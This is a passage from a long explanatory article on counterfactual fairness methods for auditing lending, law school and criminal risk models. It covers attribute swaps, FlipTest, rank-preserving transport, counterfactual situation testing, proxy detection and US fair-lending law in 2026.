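Leaving out race and sex raised the error by about 2 per cent, and the two fair models raised it by 5 to 6 per cent. The error is measured against actual first-year grades, which Kusner and colleagues think race and sex also affect. Some of the increase therefore came from removing an effect that they wanted the model to ignore.

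They then used the knowledge model to generate students' records, once with their actual race and once with a different race, and compared the predicted grades. Changing race shifted the predictions of the model that used every input and, to a lesser extent, those of the model without race. Swapping only the race attribute would have shown no effect in the second model, because race was not one of its inputs.

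Changing sex made almost no difference to either model. The estimated effect of sex on LSAT scores was the same for men and women (1.1 for both), and its effect on undergraduate grades was similar (0.93 for men and 1.06 for women).

This test assumes that the knowledge model correctly describes how students get their grades. In that model, race does not affect knowledge, so a predictor built from knowledge alone must pass, and the shifts in the other two models are only as believable as that assumption. If poorer schools teach Black pupils less law-relevant reading and writing, race affects knowledge too, and the "fair" predictor reproduces that disadvantage.

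### What the records cannot settle

In the lending example, the answer of 19 assumes that membership causes the income gap. Suppose instead that the minority is a language community concentrated in a poor region where everyone earns 8 less. Region is then a shared cause of language and income. Changing a member's language would not change her region or income, so the full counterfactual gives 3, the same as the swap. If membership causes half of the income gap and region the other half, the answer is 3 + 2 × 4 = 11.

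Records of membership, income and score could look the same in all three cases. Recording region would help, because the analyst could check whether members earn less than other people in the same region. But region may also be an effect of membership. If families moved to the poor region because landlords elsewhere refused to house members of the minority, the answer goes back to 19.

Even a correct graph does not determine the answer for an individual. Silva (2024), one of Kusner's co-authors, explains why in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Nobody can observe both the value a predictor would have if a person belonged to one group and the value it would have if she belonged to the other, so even a perfect experiment could not show how closely the two values are related.

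Suppose members earn 25 on average and others earn 33, and incomes in each group follow a bell curve of the same width. The table gives the expected rise in the lender's score for two members, depending on the correlation between a person's two possible incomes.

| Correlation between the two incomes | Member earning 20 | Member earning 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 14 |
| 0 | 29 | 9 |

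With a correlation of 1, a member who earns 5 more than her group's average would also earn 5 more than the other group's average. With a correlation of 0, her present income doesn't help predict what she would have earned, so the best guess is the other group's average of 33. The average rise across all members is 19 in every row. An auditor who has settled on a graph can therefore defend a group average far more easily than a figure for one applicant.

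The law school model that used remainders assumes that a student would keep the same remainder whatever her race, which means a correlation of 1. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that no data can test equations of this kind and say that analysts should treat them as provisional. When several causal models are plausible, they suggest looking for predictions that are nearly fair under all of them.

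Like the opioid treatment records, the law school data cover only people who got past an earlier stage, in this case applying. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness*, show that a causal model fitted only to applicants can produce the wrong counterfactuals. Suppose that without discrimination equal numbers of people in each group would score 30, 40 and 50 on a test, and that discrimination takes 10 points off every minority score. If only people who score at least 30 apply, majority applicants average 40 and minority applicants, who score 30 or 40, average 35. An analyst who sees only applicants would estimate the effect of discrimination at 5 points instead of 10.

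Fawkes and colleagues also describe an applicant whose disability halves the time she can study. She is probably exceptional, because she reached law school anyway, but the usual counterfactual would make her look like an average applicant without the disability. Silva replies that a counterfactually fair predictor can still reward her by combining the scores the same person would get with and without the disability. If the disability never raises anyone's score, she will rank at least as high as a non-disabled applicant with the same actual score. This argument establishes who ranks higher but not by how much, and a model fitted only to applicants could still underrate her.

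### Matching whole groups

*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) compares people across groups without a causal graph. It uses optimal transport to pair each person in one group with a counterpart in the other, making the total difference between partners as small as possible. It then runs the model on both partners. The people whose decision differs from their partner's form the *flipset*.

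Suppose three members of the minority earn 20, 25 and 30, and three non-members earn 28, 33 and 38. FlipTest pairs members with non-members to minimize the sum of the squared income differences. Pairing them in order of income gives the smallest possible total, 3 × 8² = 192, while pairing them in reverse order gives 2² + 8² + 18² = 392. In each pair FlipTest chooses, the non-member earns 8 more and gets a lending score 19 points higher.

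FlipTest gives this answer whether membership or region causes the income gap, so it measures an association between the groups rather than the effect of belonging to one. Black and colleagues accept this and treat a flipset as a starting point for investigation. They also see an advantage in it, because disparate impact law does not require proof that the protected attribute caused the difference.

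FlipTest assumes a measure of how different two people are instead of a graph. Any sensible measure pairs people in order when there is only one input, but the choice of measure affects the pairing when there are several. Black and colleagues did not rescale the law school data, so a gap of one LSAT point counted as much as a gap of one grade point, although the LSAT scores run up to 48 and the grades only up to 4.

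FlipTest tested a model that used grades, LSAT score, race and sex to predict whether a student would finish the first year in the top half of the class. The model placed 835 Black students in the bottom half but their White counterparts in the top half, and there were no cases in the opposite direction. When the counterparts came from Kusner's causal model instead, there were 811 cases, again all in one direction. The students on FlipTest's list tended to have higher grades and LSAT scores than those on the list from Kusner's model.

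The similar totals are weaker support than they seem, because both methods turn the Black students' records into a set that resembles the White students' records. When all the changed decisions go one way, their number must be close to the gap between the two groups' success rates multiplied by the number of Black students, whichever individuals the method picks. The pairing was also approximate, because Black and colleagues learned it with a neural network. In a check with two samples of 10,000 from the same population and a model chosen to magnify errors, the pairing changed the decision for 315 people. An ideal pairing of unlimited data would have changed none.

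FlipTest is more informative where a model favours some members of a group and penalises others. Black and colleagues simulated data on job applicants in which women had longer hair and less work experience than men. They trained a hiring model to select men and women at similar rates without using gender as an input, and it did so by favouring long hair. It selected 30 per cent of the women and 27 per cent of the men. The overall rates looked fair, and an attribute swap could find nothing because gender was not an input. But FlipTest identified 1,215 of 10,000 women who were selected when their male counterparts were rejected, and 715 who were rejected when their male counterparts were selected. These 715 women tended to have shorter hair and more experience than the average woman.

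### Keeping a person's rank

Other methods need a causal graph but not its equations. Plečko and Meinshausen introduced one, Fairadapt, in 2020. *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic, 2024) develops another, sequential transport, which applies optimal transport to one predictor at a time. Both methods follow the order of the graph's arrows and move a person to the same rank in the other group.

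If a Black student's undergraduate grades are better than those of 40 per cent of Black students, her counterfactual grades are better than those of 40 per cent of White students. For the LSAT, the method finds her rank among Black students with grades like her actual ones, then gives her the score at that rank among White students with grades like her counterfactual ones. Fairadapt estimates these ranks with quantile regression, which predicts a chosen percentile instead of an average. Sequential transport estimates the distributions for Black and White students and converts one into the other.

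The methods replace the equations with the assumption that people keep their rank, which amounts to choosing the top row of the table of correlations. The methods also need enough people with similar values of the earlier predictors, and Fernandes Machado and colleagues warn that the estimates become less robust as more arrows lead into a predictor.

They applied three methods to the law school data, assuming that undergraduate grades influence LSAT scores. Two simple regression models, one with race and one without, predicted the chance that a student's first-year grade would be above the median. The table shows how much this chance rose, on average, when each method replaced Black students' records with their White counterfactuals.

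| Method | Model with race | Model without race |
|---|---|---|
| Fairadapt | 38.1 points | 19.2 points |
| Matching whole groups | 37.3 points | 18.2 points |
| Sequential transport | 37.2 points | 18.2 points |

For the model without race, the whole rise of 18 or 19 points comes through grades and LSAT scores.

The methods agree closely because each converts the Black students' records into something like the White students' records, which brings the average counterfactual score close to the average score of actual White students. Subtracting one group's average prediction from the other's would therefore give roughly the figures in the table. If race shares no causes with grades or LSAT scores, as the graph assumes, this raw gap is also the total effect. The more elaborate methods add a counterfactual for each student. Unlike the averages, these individual figures depend on people keeping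 their rank.

Counterfactual scores can also depend on which predictor is assumed to influence the other. In a simulation with two predictors by Fernandes Machado and colleagues, one person had a score of 18.2 per cent. The counterfactual score was 61.4 per cent if the first predictor influenced the second, and 56.3 per cent if the second influenced the first. Changing the protected attribute alone lowered the person's score by 10.7 points, which would have suggested that the person benefited from belonging to the disadvantaged group.

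### Testing one person's complaint

A rejected applicant who complains of discrimination needs evidence about her own case. One established approach, *situation testing*, compares the decisions on people similar to her in her own group and in the other group. For the comparison with the other group, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, use a causal model to work out what her record would have been in that group, and then look for people similar to that counterfactual rather than to her actual record.

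Alvarez and Ruggieri give the example of a woman who earns $35,000 and has been refused a bank loan. Standard situation testing might compare the 15 women most like her with the 15 men most like her, who also earn about $35,000. In their causal model, being a woman has lowered her salary and savings, and as a man she would have earned $50,796 and had $13,852 in savings. They therefore compare the same 15 women with the 15 men closest to those figures. If the bank rejected a larger share of the women than of the men, this counts as a possible case of discrimination.

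The bank in this simulation approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance exceeds $225,000. The woman's male counterfactual has a better record than she does, but his total is only $50,796 + 5 × $13,852 = $120,056. The bank would have refused him too, so the audit yields no finding of unfairness in her case.

Alvarez and Ruggieri ran both versions on 5,000 simulated loan applications and on the law school data. The law school records are real, but the researchers invented the admission decisions using a rule based on the median grades and LSAT scores at Yale. The rule admitted only 505 of the 21,790 people. The table shows the number of cases found with 15 neighbours in each group, with the number that were statistically significant in brackets.

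| Data and complainants | Standard situation testing | Counterfactual version |
|---|---|---|
| Loans: 1,712 women | 55 (44) | 288 (272) |
| Law school: about 3,500 non-White applicants | 33 (28) | 256 (244) |
| Law school: about 9,500 women | 77 (57) | 78 (43) |

The counterfactual version found about five times as many cases in the loan data and almost eight times as many for race in the law school data. For sex it found only one more case, and fewer of its cases were significant. This fits Kusner's estimate that sex barely affects LSAT scores. The admission rule weights undergraduate grades at 60 per cent and the LSAT at 40 per cent without putting them on the same scale. One LSAT point therefore counts as much as two thirds of a grade point, and admission depends mostly on the LSAT. A woman's male counterfactual has almost the same LSAT score, so both versions compare her with similar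 men.

A larger count does not mean a more accurate test. Neither the bank nor the law school uses race or sex as an input, so two people with identical records always get the same decision. Standard testing finds cases only because the nearest neighbours are not identical. Among the loan cases that both versions found, the men in the standard comparison earned about $1,800 more on average than the women, enough to matter near the cut-off. The extra cases in the counterfactual version come from the assumption that race or sex has lowered people's qualifications. In the loan data that assumption is true, because the researchers wrote it into the simulation. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the bank rejected 60.9 per cent of women and 39.2 per cent of men. Replacing the women's records with their counterfactuals cut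 the women's rejection rate to 38.7 per cent. In the law school data, nobody knows whether the causal model is right.

The method compares groups of neighbours because courts often want evidence that a decision was part of a pattern, which a single comparison between a woman and her counterfactual cannot supply. When the woman and her counterfactual were included in their groups, the method found 420 loan cases, but the bank rejected the woman and accepted her counterfactual in only 376. The extra cases lie near the cut-off and need careful interpretation. Because the method tests every woman in the data, a woman who got her loan can count as a case if the bank refused some of the women most like her.

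The significance test also overstates certainty in small groups. For one complainant, the bank had rejected all 16 women and none of the 16 men, and the method's confidence interval for the difference in rejection rates ran from 100 per cent to 100 per cent. Thirty-two decisions are too few to establish the difference that precisely. Alvarez and Ruggieri point to exact methods for small samples, which would avoid this problem.

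Alvarez and Ruggieri also tested complaints by non-White women in two ways. European law recognises *multiple discrimination*, in which a person suffers separately because of race and because of sex, but not *intersectional discrimination*, in which a person suffers because of the combination. The counterfactual version found 8 cases under the first definition and 130 under the second. They take this as support for legal scholars who want the law to recognise intersectional claims, but a simpler explanation is that the first definition requires evidence of sex discrimination, and these data contain very little. In the cases that met only the second definition, the rejection rates were 96 and 94 per cent in the sex comparison, and 93 and 23 per cent in the race comparison. A lawyer could bring nearly all of these complaints as race discrimination alone.

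If a complainant shows a disparity, the bank can still defend using income as a business need. Alvarez and Ruggieri expect that this defense would often succeed, and they describe their results as preliminary evidence for a court to weigh. They see the causal model as a view that the parties should agree on before the test, not as established fact. Agreement may be hard to reach in a lawsuit, because one side benefits if the model assumes that race has a large effect on qualifications and the other benefits if it assumes a small one.

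### Can anyone change race alone?

All these methods assume that an analyst can change race in a person's record and then trace the effects. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objected to this in 2018 and developed the argument with Lily Hu in 2020. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) set it out in detail in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*.

A causal model needs causes that someone could, at least in principle, change separately from everything else in the model. Kohler-Hausmann and Hu argue that race is a social category made up partly of what analysts list as its effects, such as names, schooling and work. On this view, changing race while holding those fixed is like changing an object from red to blue while keeping it crimson. Mossé and colleagues give the example of a job applicant named Jamal who studied at Howard University, a historically Black institution.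 If an experimenter changes his race to White but keeps his name and degree, the name and degree no longer mean what they did on his original CV, so more than one thing has changed.

Alvarez and Ruggieri present their method as an answer because it lets the other characteristics change along with race. It does address the complaint that Black and White applicants with the same record may not be comparable. But their causal model still has an arrow from race to LSAT scores, which treats the two as separate. If group membership partly consists of income, changing the group in the lending example may still make a 19-point difference, but it would no longer make sense to divide those points into 3 for membership and 16 for income.

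Several replies replace race with something easier to change. Greiner and Rubin proposed studying the decision-maker's perception of race, and Weinberger proposed studying the signals that convey it, both of which experimenters can manipulate. In a well-known study, researchers sent employers CVs with randomly assigned names, and those with White-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks. Sen and Wasow treat race as a bundle of parts and ask whether any one of them leads to worse treatment. Kusner and colleagues similarly regard "changing race" as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. Silva dismisses as an "old favorite zombie" the argument that race cannot be a cause because nobody can change it.

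Mossé and colleagues try to keep race itself as the cause. They compare it to the colour of an object shown to a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. Nobody can change the colour without also changing the shade, but it still makes sense to say the bird pecked because the object was red. Race could likewise be a summary of many narrower characteristics, and it causes an outcome if changing it changes the outcome through those characteristics.

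This works well when every way of making the change has about the same effect, as when the bird pecks at both crimson and scarlet. In the lending example, the effect depends on the replacement. Replacing a member who earns 30 with a non-member who earns 30 adds 3 points to the score, while replacing her with a non-member who earns 38 adds 19. Analysts have to say which replacement they mean and why it is the right one for judging discrimination. Mossé and colleagues agree that their framework cannot make this choice, which is partly a moral one, but say that analysts who use it must state their choice openly.

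American courts have worried less about this problem. In a 2020 ruling on sex discrimination at work, the Supreme Court said its test was to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An attribute swap does this literally, changing only the protected attribute and checking whether the prediction changes.

Someone auditing a deployed model can also avoid much of the dispute by claiming only that the swap tests how the system responds to a recorded label, which is true whatever race turns out to be. In the lending example, the swap shows that the lender takes 3 points off anyone whose file carries the minority code.

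This defence does not apply to a stand-in model of human decisions. A loan officer may have heard an accent, recognised a surname or seen a face, and the code in the file records none of these separately. An analyst who changes the code in a model of that officer's decisions still has to say which of these cues would have been different.

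## Mortgage and credit models: when ethnicity is not an input

If a lender's model has no ethnicity column, the swap difference is zero for everyone, however the model uses postcode or any other proxy. The same would have been true for nationality in Amsterdam's welfare model.

Suppose a lender scores 100 majority and 100 minority applicants by postcode alone. Everyone in the Hill district gets 0.70, everyone in the Docks gets 0.50, and the lender approves scores of 0.60 or more.

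| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants living in Hill | 80 | 20 |
| Applicants living in the Docks | 20 | 80 |
| Average score | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Share approved | 80% | 20% |
| Swap difference | 0 | 0 |

The lender approves four times as many majority applicants as minority applicants, but the audit finds no effect of ethnicity. The auditor could have predicted this without running the model, because ethnicity is not on the list of inputs.

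If people in the Docks default far more often, postcode may help predict risk, so the gap in approvals doesn't show whether the model is fair either. Whether the lender may use postcode even then depends on the law.

### American lending law in late 2026

Two federal laws forbid discrimination in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers all kinds of credit, and the Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other housing transactions. According to *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024), both prohibit disparate treatment, meaning intentional or direct discrimination. A lender that used race as an input to its credit score would risk a charge of disparate treatment.

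From 1977, the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act recognised an "effects test" for disparate impact, under which a neutral practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately hurt a protected group. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test and declared that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002* page. The change took effect on 21 July.

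A neutral input now breaches the regulation only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to help or harm a protected group. In the example, the lender would have to have chosen postcode to favour or exclude one of the groups, and an auditor cannot show that just by finding a proxy in the model.

The CFPB says it is following the wording of the Act. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group whose lawyers are challenging the rule in court, disputes this in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. It points out that Congress modelled the Act on *Griggs*, the case about high-school diplomas, and that courts may reject the agency's reading. One lawsuit against the rule began in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association filed another on 29 October, according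 to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims because the Supreme Court upheld such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains that the CFPB's rule matters most for credit cards, car finance and personal loans. State laws also remain in force, and several recognise disparate impact. However, federal enforcement has weakened further. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims in August.

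### Matching Black and White mortgage applicants

An auditor can compare real applicants from different groups instead of editing records. Ghoba and Colaner (2021) did this in *Counterfactual Fairness in Mortgage Lending via Matching and Randomization*, using US home-purchase applications from 2019. Lenders approved 89.8 per cent of the 2,824,322 applications from non-Hispanic White people and 76.7 per cent of the 362,652 from Black people.

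For each Black application, the researchers looked for a White one with the same sex, state, loan type and lien status (whether the lender would have first claim on the property). Both also had to be in the same brackets for income, debt relative to income, and loan relative to property value. The researchers found matches for 94 per cent of the Black applications. The gaps in approvals and interest rates narrowed after matching but did not disappear.

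Ghoba and Colaner then trained models to predict approvals and interest rates in four ways:

1. Use the original data and every input, including race.
2. Use the original data without race.
3. Use only matched pairs, without race.
4. Use only matched pairs, without race, after tossing a coin for each pair and exchanging the partners' outcomes if it lands heads.

The coin toss removes any remaining link between race and outcome. If a lender charged a Black applicant 4.5 per cent and the White applicant paired with her 4.0 per cent, each is equally likely to have either rate in the training data.

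The researchers measured unfairness as the average absolute difference between the model's predictions for the two members of each pair, using pairs held out of training. For interest rates, the difference is in percentage points, so a value of 0.0317 amounts to about $95 a year in interest on a $300,000 loan.

| Training procedure | Forest: unfairness | Forest: typical error | Linear model: unfairness | Linear model: typical error |
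|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 0.0317 | 0.772 | 0.1124 | 0.910 |
| Without race | 0.0316 | 0.772 | 0.0244 | 0.911 |
| Matched pairs, without race | 0.0297 | 0.763 | 0.0229 | 0.865 |
| Matched pairs, without race, outcomes exchanged | 0.0217 | 0.758 | 0.0218 | 0.865 |

Both models ended up almost equally unfair, and neither became less accurate. Leaving out race produced nearly all of the linear model's improvement but almost none of the forest's, which suggests that the forest had barely used race.

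Most of the forest's improvement came from exchanging outcomes between partners, and that improvement could have occurred even if lenders had ignored race. Partners share brackets but not exact figures, so one might earn $54,000 and the other $106,000. A model that doesn't use race can give them different predictions only because of such differences. Exchanging outcomes makes each partner equally likely to have either one, so the training data provide less basis for distinguishing between them.

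Imprecise matching also explains why the measure never reached zero. Ghoba and Colaner conclude that balancing the data does not make a model perfectly fair, but the measure uses absolute differences, which cannot cancel out. If the predicted rate is 0.02 points higher for the Black borrower in half of the pairs and 0.02 points lower in the other half, the measure is 0.02, even though the average predicted rate is the same for both groups.

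For approvals, leaving out race cut the forest's measure from 0.0366 to 0.0042 (from 3.7 to 0.4 percentage points in the predicted chance of approval). Training on matched pairs raised it slightly, to 0.0074.

### What the matched pairs leave out

The public data contain no credit scores or payment histories. If the Black applicants in the matched pairs have lower credit scores on average, lenders who apply one rule to everyone will still approve fewer of them. Unrecorded differences between clinics could produce a racial gap in waits for opioid treatment in the same way. Ghoba and Colaner say race alone explains the gaps that remain after matching, but their own causal graph has an arrow from race to credit score. Past discrimination may well have lowered Black applicants' scores, but that is a different problem from a lender treating two people with the same score differently.

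Matching can also remove part of the disparity that the audit is meant to measure, as could happen in the opioid study if referrals were held fixed. If brokers steer Black borrowers towards a more expensive type of loan, matching on loan type hides that harm.

When a model does not use race, these pairs miss almost the same disparities as the attribute swap, because partners resemble each other on every input the model uses. In the postcode example, an auditor who matched on postcode would pair people with identical scores and find no disparity, so she has to leave a proxy out of the matching to expose it.

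### The same decision for different reasons

Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, pair each applicant with the person in the other group who has the same label and the most similar finances. They reject the plain attribute swap because changing someone's race while keeping their postcode can produce a combination that is rare in a segregated city. The matching uses financial measures, including income and debt-to-income ratio, but not postcode, so paired applicants may live in very different neighbourhoods.

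The aim is to find out whether a model that treats two paired applicants alike does so for the same reasons. It might approve one mainly because of income and the other mainly because of years in a job, a difference that approval rates would not reveal.

To measure this, they use integrated gradients, a technique that divides a score among the inputs. It moves from a baseline record to the applicant's record in small steps and adds up how much each input changes the score. Both partners need the same baseline. Suppose one earns $60,000 in a group that averages $50,000, and the other earns $62,000 in a group that averages $55,000. If each group's average were the baseline, income's contribution would be proportional to 10 for the first and 7 for the second, even if the model treated income identically. A shared baseline of $50,000 gives 10 and 12, in line with their actual incomes.

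Popoola and Sheppard then compare each input's proportional contribution to the two partners' scores. Their inconsistency measure runs from 0, when the proportions are identical, to 1, when every contribution points the opposite way. They tested an ordinary neural network and one that they also trained to keep error rates and reasons similar across groups. The last two columns show how many people got the same decision as their partner for different reasons.

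| Data and groups | Inconsistency, ordinary | Inconsistency, retrained | Different reasons, ordinary | Different reasons, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit: 1,000 people, by sex | 0.559 | 0.208 | 67.9% | 17.1% |
| US census incomes: 48,842 people, by sex | 0.478 | 0.083 | 67.8% | 1.0% |
| US mortgages, 2024, by race | 0.360 | 0.159 | 50.7% | 1.0% |
| Simulation: 10,000 people | 0.293 | 0.275 | 38.9% | 30.0% |

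The paper's discussion gives 0.26 for the retrained mortgage model, not 0.159. On the German data, three established methods for making outcomes fairer raised the share with different reasons to about 90 per cent.

These figures probably overstate how often the models treated groups differently. For example, suppose a model adds income to years at the current address, giving both the same weight for everyone, with a baseline of zero for each. If two partners both have an income of 1, but one has 0 for years at the address and the other has 0.75, their contributions are (1, 0) and (1, 0.75). The inconsistency is 0.32, although the model applies one formula to both people. Popoola and Sheppard accept that differences between partners can raise the measure. Their simulation suggests that the problem is serious. Its labels depended only on finances, which were unrelated to group membership, and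 the ordinary network predicted them almost perfectly, but it still appeared to use different reasons for 39 per cent of people.

The ordinary mortgage model had a suspiciously high AUC of 0.998 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while Ghoba and Colaner's forest reached 0.78 on similar records. Such accuracy suggests that one of the inputs reveals the decision, perhaps because lenders fill in that field only for certain applications.

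On the German data, training for consistent reasons alone eliminated the gap in error rates between men and women. Popoola and Sheppard take this as a sign that fair outcomes may follow from fair reasoning. But that model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.8235. Because 70 per cent of applicants in these data are good risks, a model that approved everyone would get exactly the same score and would also have no gap in error rates.

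Popoola and Sheppard write that they "do not claim causal counterfactual validity". A matched partner is a substitute for the applicant, not an estimate of what the applicant's own record would have been in another group. Their technique also requires a model whose score changes smoothly with its inputs. A random forest's score changes in jumps, so an auditor would need another way to divide it among the inputs.

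### Finding a proxy inside the model

In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) look for proxies in the model's code. They split the model into a component and everything that uses the component's output. The model uses a proxy if the component's output is strongly associated with the protected attribute and changing that output can change the decision.

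They illustrate this with four small decision trees for home loans. Two postcodes are mostly White and two are mostly Black, and applicants' interest in a loan, high or low, is unrelated to race. The table shows the case in which the postcodes identify race perfectly and half of each group has high interest.

| How the tree decides | Does the swap change decisions? | Do approval rates differ? | Is there a proxy in use? |
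|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses Black applicants | Yes | Yes | Yes, race itself |
| Refuses the Black postcodes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Refuses one Black and one White postcode | No | No | No |
| Approves high interest in White postcodes and low interest in Black ones | No | No | Yes |

In the last tree, the bank offers loans to Black applicants who are unlikely to accept them and refuses those who want them. Comparing approval rates does not reveal this, because the rates are equal, and neither does swapping the attribute. An auditor can see it by reading the tree, which uses postcodes to sort people by race and then applies opposite rules to each group.

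Real proxies are imperfect, so Datta and colleagues measure both parts of the definition, association and influence, by degree. Association runs from 0, when the component and the protected attribute are unrelated, to 1, when each perfectly predicts the other. The measure requires prediction in both directions because, with enough inputs, some combination of them will nearly always predict race. Influence is the chance that a decision changes when the component's output is replaced with that of a randomly chosen person. The auditor chooses a minimum for each measure, and the software checks every component of the model against both.

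An auditor who sets the minimum association high enough to catch only near-perfect proxies would miss postcode in the Hill and Docks example. Postcode has an influence of 0.5 but an association of only 0.16, even though the lender approves 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other.

This method works on random forests, though it can be slow because the same component may appear in many trees. It requires data on applicants' race and access to the model's code. Testing the model from outside is not enough, because Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy four reasonable requirements for detecting proxies. Because the method relies on code, two models with identical scores can get different verdicts if their code differs. People must also decide whether each proxy is acceptable, since a lender may have a good business reason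 for using it.

### What an applicant would have to change

An auditor who cannot see a credit model's code can test it for bias by starting with refused applications. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness*, Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023) take a refused applicant's record and generate up to 100 altered versions that the model would approve. A second model, trained to predict gender from the same inputs, then classifies the original and altered records. The researchers treat it as a sign of bias if women's records tend to be classified as male after the changes, while men's are still classified as male.

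Researchers tested a random forest that predicted, without using gender, whether people in US census data earned at least $50,000. The predicted gender changed more often for women than for men, by 73 percentage points. The difference was still 71 points after the researchers removed other sensitive inputs and everything closely correlated with them, because the remaining inputs, such as occupation and weekly hours, still predicted gender fairly well.

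The result is a warning sign, but Cornacchia and colleagues go too far when they say that such a change demonstrates bias. Suppose a bank considers only income, and most high earners in the data are men. A rejected woman can then be approved only if her income rises, which makes her record look more typical of a man. The test would flag the bank even if income predicted repayment equally well for both sexes. It shows that rejected women would need characteristics more common among men to be approved, which would be relevant to a claim of disparate impact but doesn't establish that the bank is using income as a substitute for gender.

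Their evidence on credit itself is thin. In the German data, the difference for the forest was 15 or 37 points, depending on how the researchers generated the altered records. The test set had only 100 people, and the model that predicted gender was right 69 per cent of the time, about as often as it would have been by guessing "male" for everyone.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender can answer all of these tests by saying that it needs the input, a defence that American disparate-impact law allows. Once a plaintiff shows that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, the lender must show that the practice serves a legitimate business need. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would meet that need with less discriminatory effect.

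Suppose 100 majority and 100 minority applicants would all repay, but the lender's model refuses 10 of the majority applicants and 30 of the minority applicants. Another model refuses 20 from each group and approves no more defaulters than the first. It makes no more mistakes overall and has no gap between the groups, so the lender cannot justify the gap by saying that accuracy requires it.

Gillis and colleagues apply this argument by searching for an alternative to the lender's present model. The alternative must refuse no larger a share of people who would repay, and approve no larger a share of people who would default, than the present model does. Among linear models that meet these conditions, their software looks for the one with the smallest gap between groups in wrongful refusals. It also calculates a limit below which no such model could reduce the gap, so the search can find a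 better model or show that no linear model would be better on those data.

The 18 audits covered three data sets and used logistic regressions and random forests as the lender's model. In data from the scoring company FICO, the logistic regression's rates of wrongful refusal for people with short credit histories and for other applicants differed by 13.9 percentage points. The search found a model with a gap of 3.3 points that also made fewer wrongful refusals and fewer wrongful approvals. For the random forest, it reduced the gap from 1.4 points to zero. A short credit history is not a protected attribute, but lenders use it in internal audits because it tends to affect protected groups unequally.

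The search found a model with a smaller gap in every audit, partly because it fitted the alternatives to the same records it used to measure the improvement. The improvement persisted on new records in 15 of the 18 cases. Small samples also make the verdicts sensitive to individual borrowers. Gillis and colleagues conclude that no suitable alternative exists for the forests trained on the German data, because the linear models approved slightly too many defaulters, for example 49.2 per cent instead of 47.5. These percentages imply about 59 defaulters, so the difference was one person.

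Failing to find a linear alternative to a forest also doesn't rule out a fairer forest. A successful search gives a court or regulator a working replacement that would serve the lender equally well, which an attribute swap cannot provide. The auditor does not have to identify the proxy, and the search can be done whether or not race was an input. However, courts have rarely reached this stage of a case, and after the CFPB's change it matters mainly for mortgages and under state law.

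### Refused applicants have no repayment record

The search depends on knowing who would have repaid, but lenders observe repayment only for applicants they approve. Suppose a lender approves 400 of 1,000 minority applicants, and 380 of them repay. Of the 600 it refuses, 420 would have repaid. The lender has wrongly refused 420 of 800 creditworthy applicants, or 52.5 per cent, but the rate calculated from its repayment records is zero because those records cover only approved applicants.

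The missing outcomes also distort the search for alternative models. If a new model would approve many of those 420 people, its measured performance does not improve, because the records do not show whether they would have repaid. Refusing some of the 380 known repayers, however, lowers its measured performance. The search therefore favours models that resemble the old one.

Using approval as the label avoids the gap in the data, but it means that Ghoba and Colaner's models predict what lenders decided, not whether those decisions were right. The same is true of Popoola and Sheppard's mortgage model, because the public records contain no repayment data. If lenders hold Black applicants to a higher standard, two people with the same label are not equally creditworthy, which undermines matching them on that label.

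An attribute swap needs no repayment data, because it compares only scores. A lender could find out whether refused applicants would repay by approving a small random sample of them, much as Rotterdam planned to retrain its welfare model on randomly selected cases. In the example, lending to 5 per cent of the refused applicants would add 30 loans, and about nine of them would default.

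## Arrest forecasts: scoring Black defendants as if they were White

An attribute swap changes only one column of a record, setting it to the reference group's value. In *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Optimal Transport*, Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021) base the whole forecast on the reference group. They train a model on White defendants alone, then alter Black defendants' records until, as a group, they resemble White defendants' records.

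The model forecasts whether a defendant released at arraignment will be arrested for a violent crime within 21 months. An arraignment is the hearing soon after an arrest at which an American magistrate decides whether to release the defendant. The data are a random sample of 300,000 arraignments in one large metropolitan area. The researchers kept 21 of 70 possible inputs. Most of the 21 were counts of serious prior arrests and current charges, and the others included age, sex and age at first adult charge. The researchers left out race, postcode, marital status, employment, juvenile records and minor arrests, mostly to meet objections that these were biased or unfair.

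### Why training on White defendants was not enough

The model consists of boosted trees. Everyone in its training data was White, so it could not learn any link between race and arrest. The researchers also chose this data to avoid records that heavier policing of Black people might have inflated.

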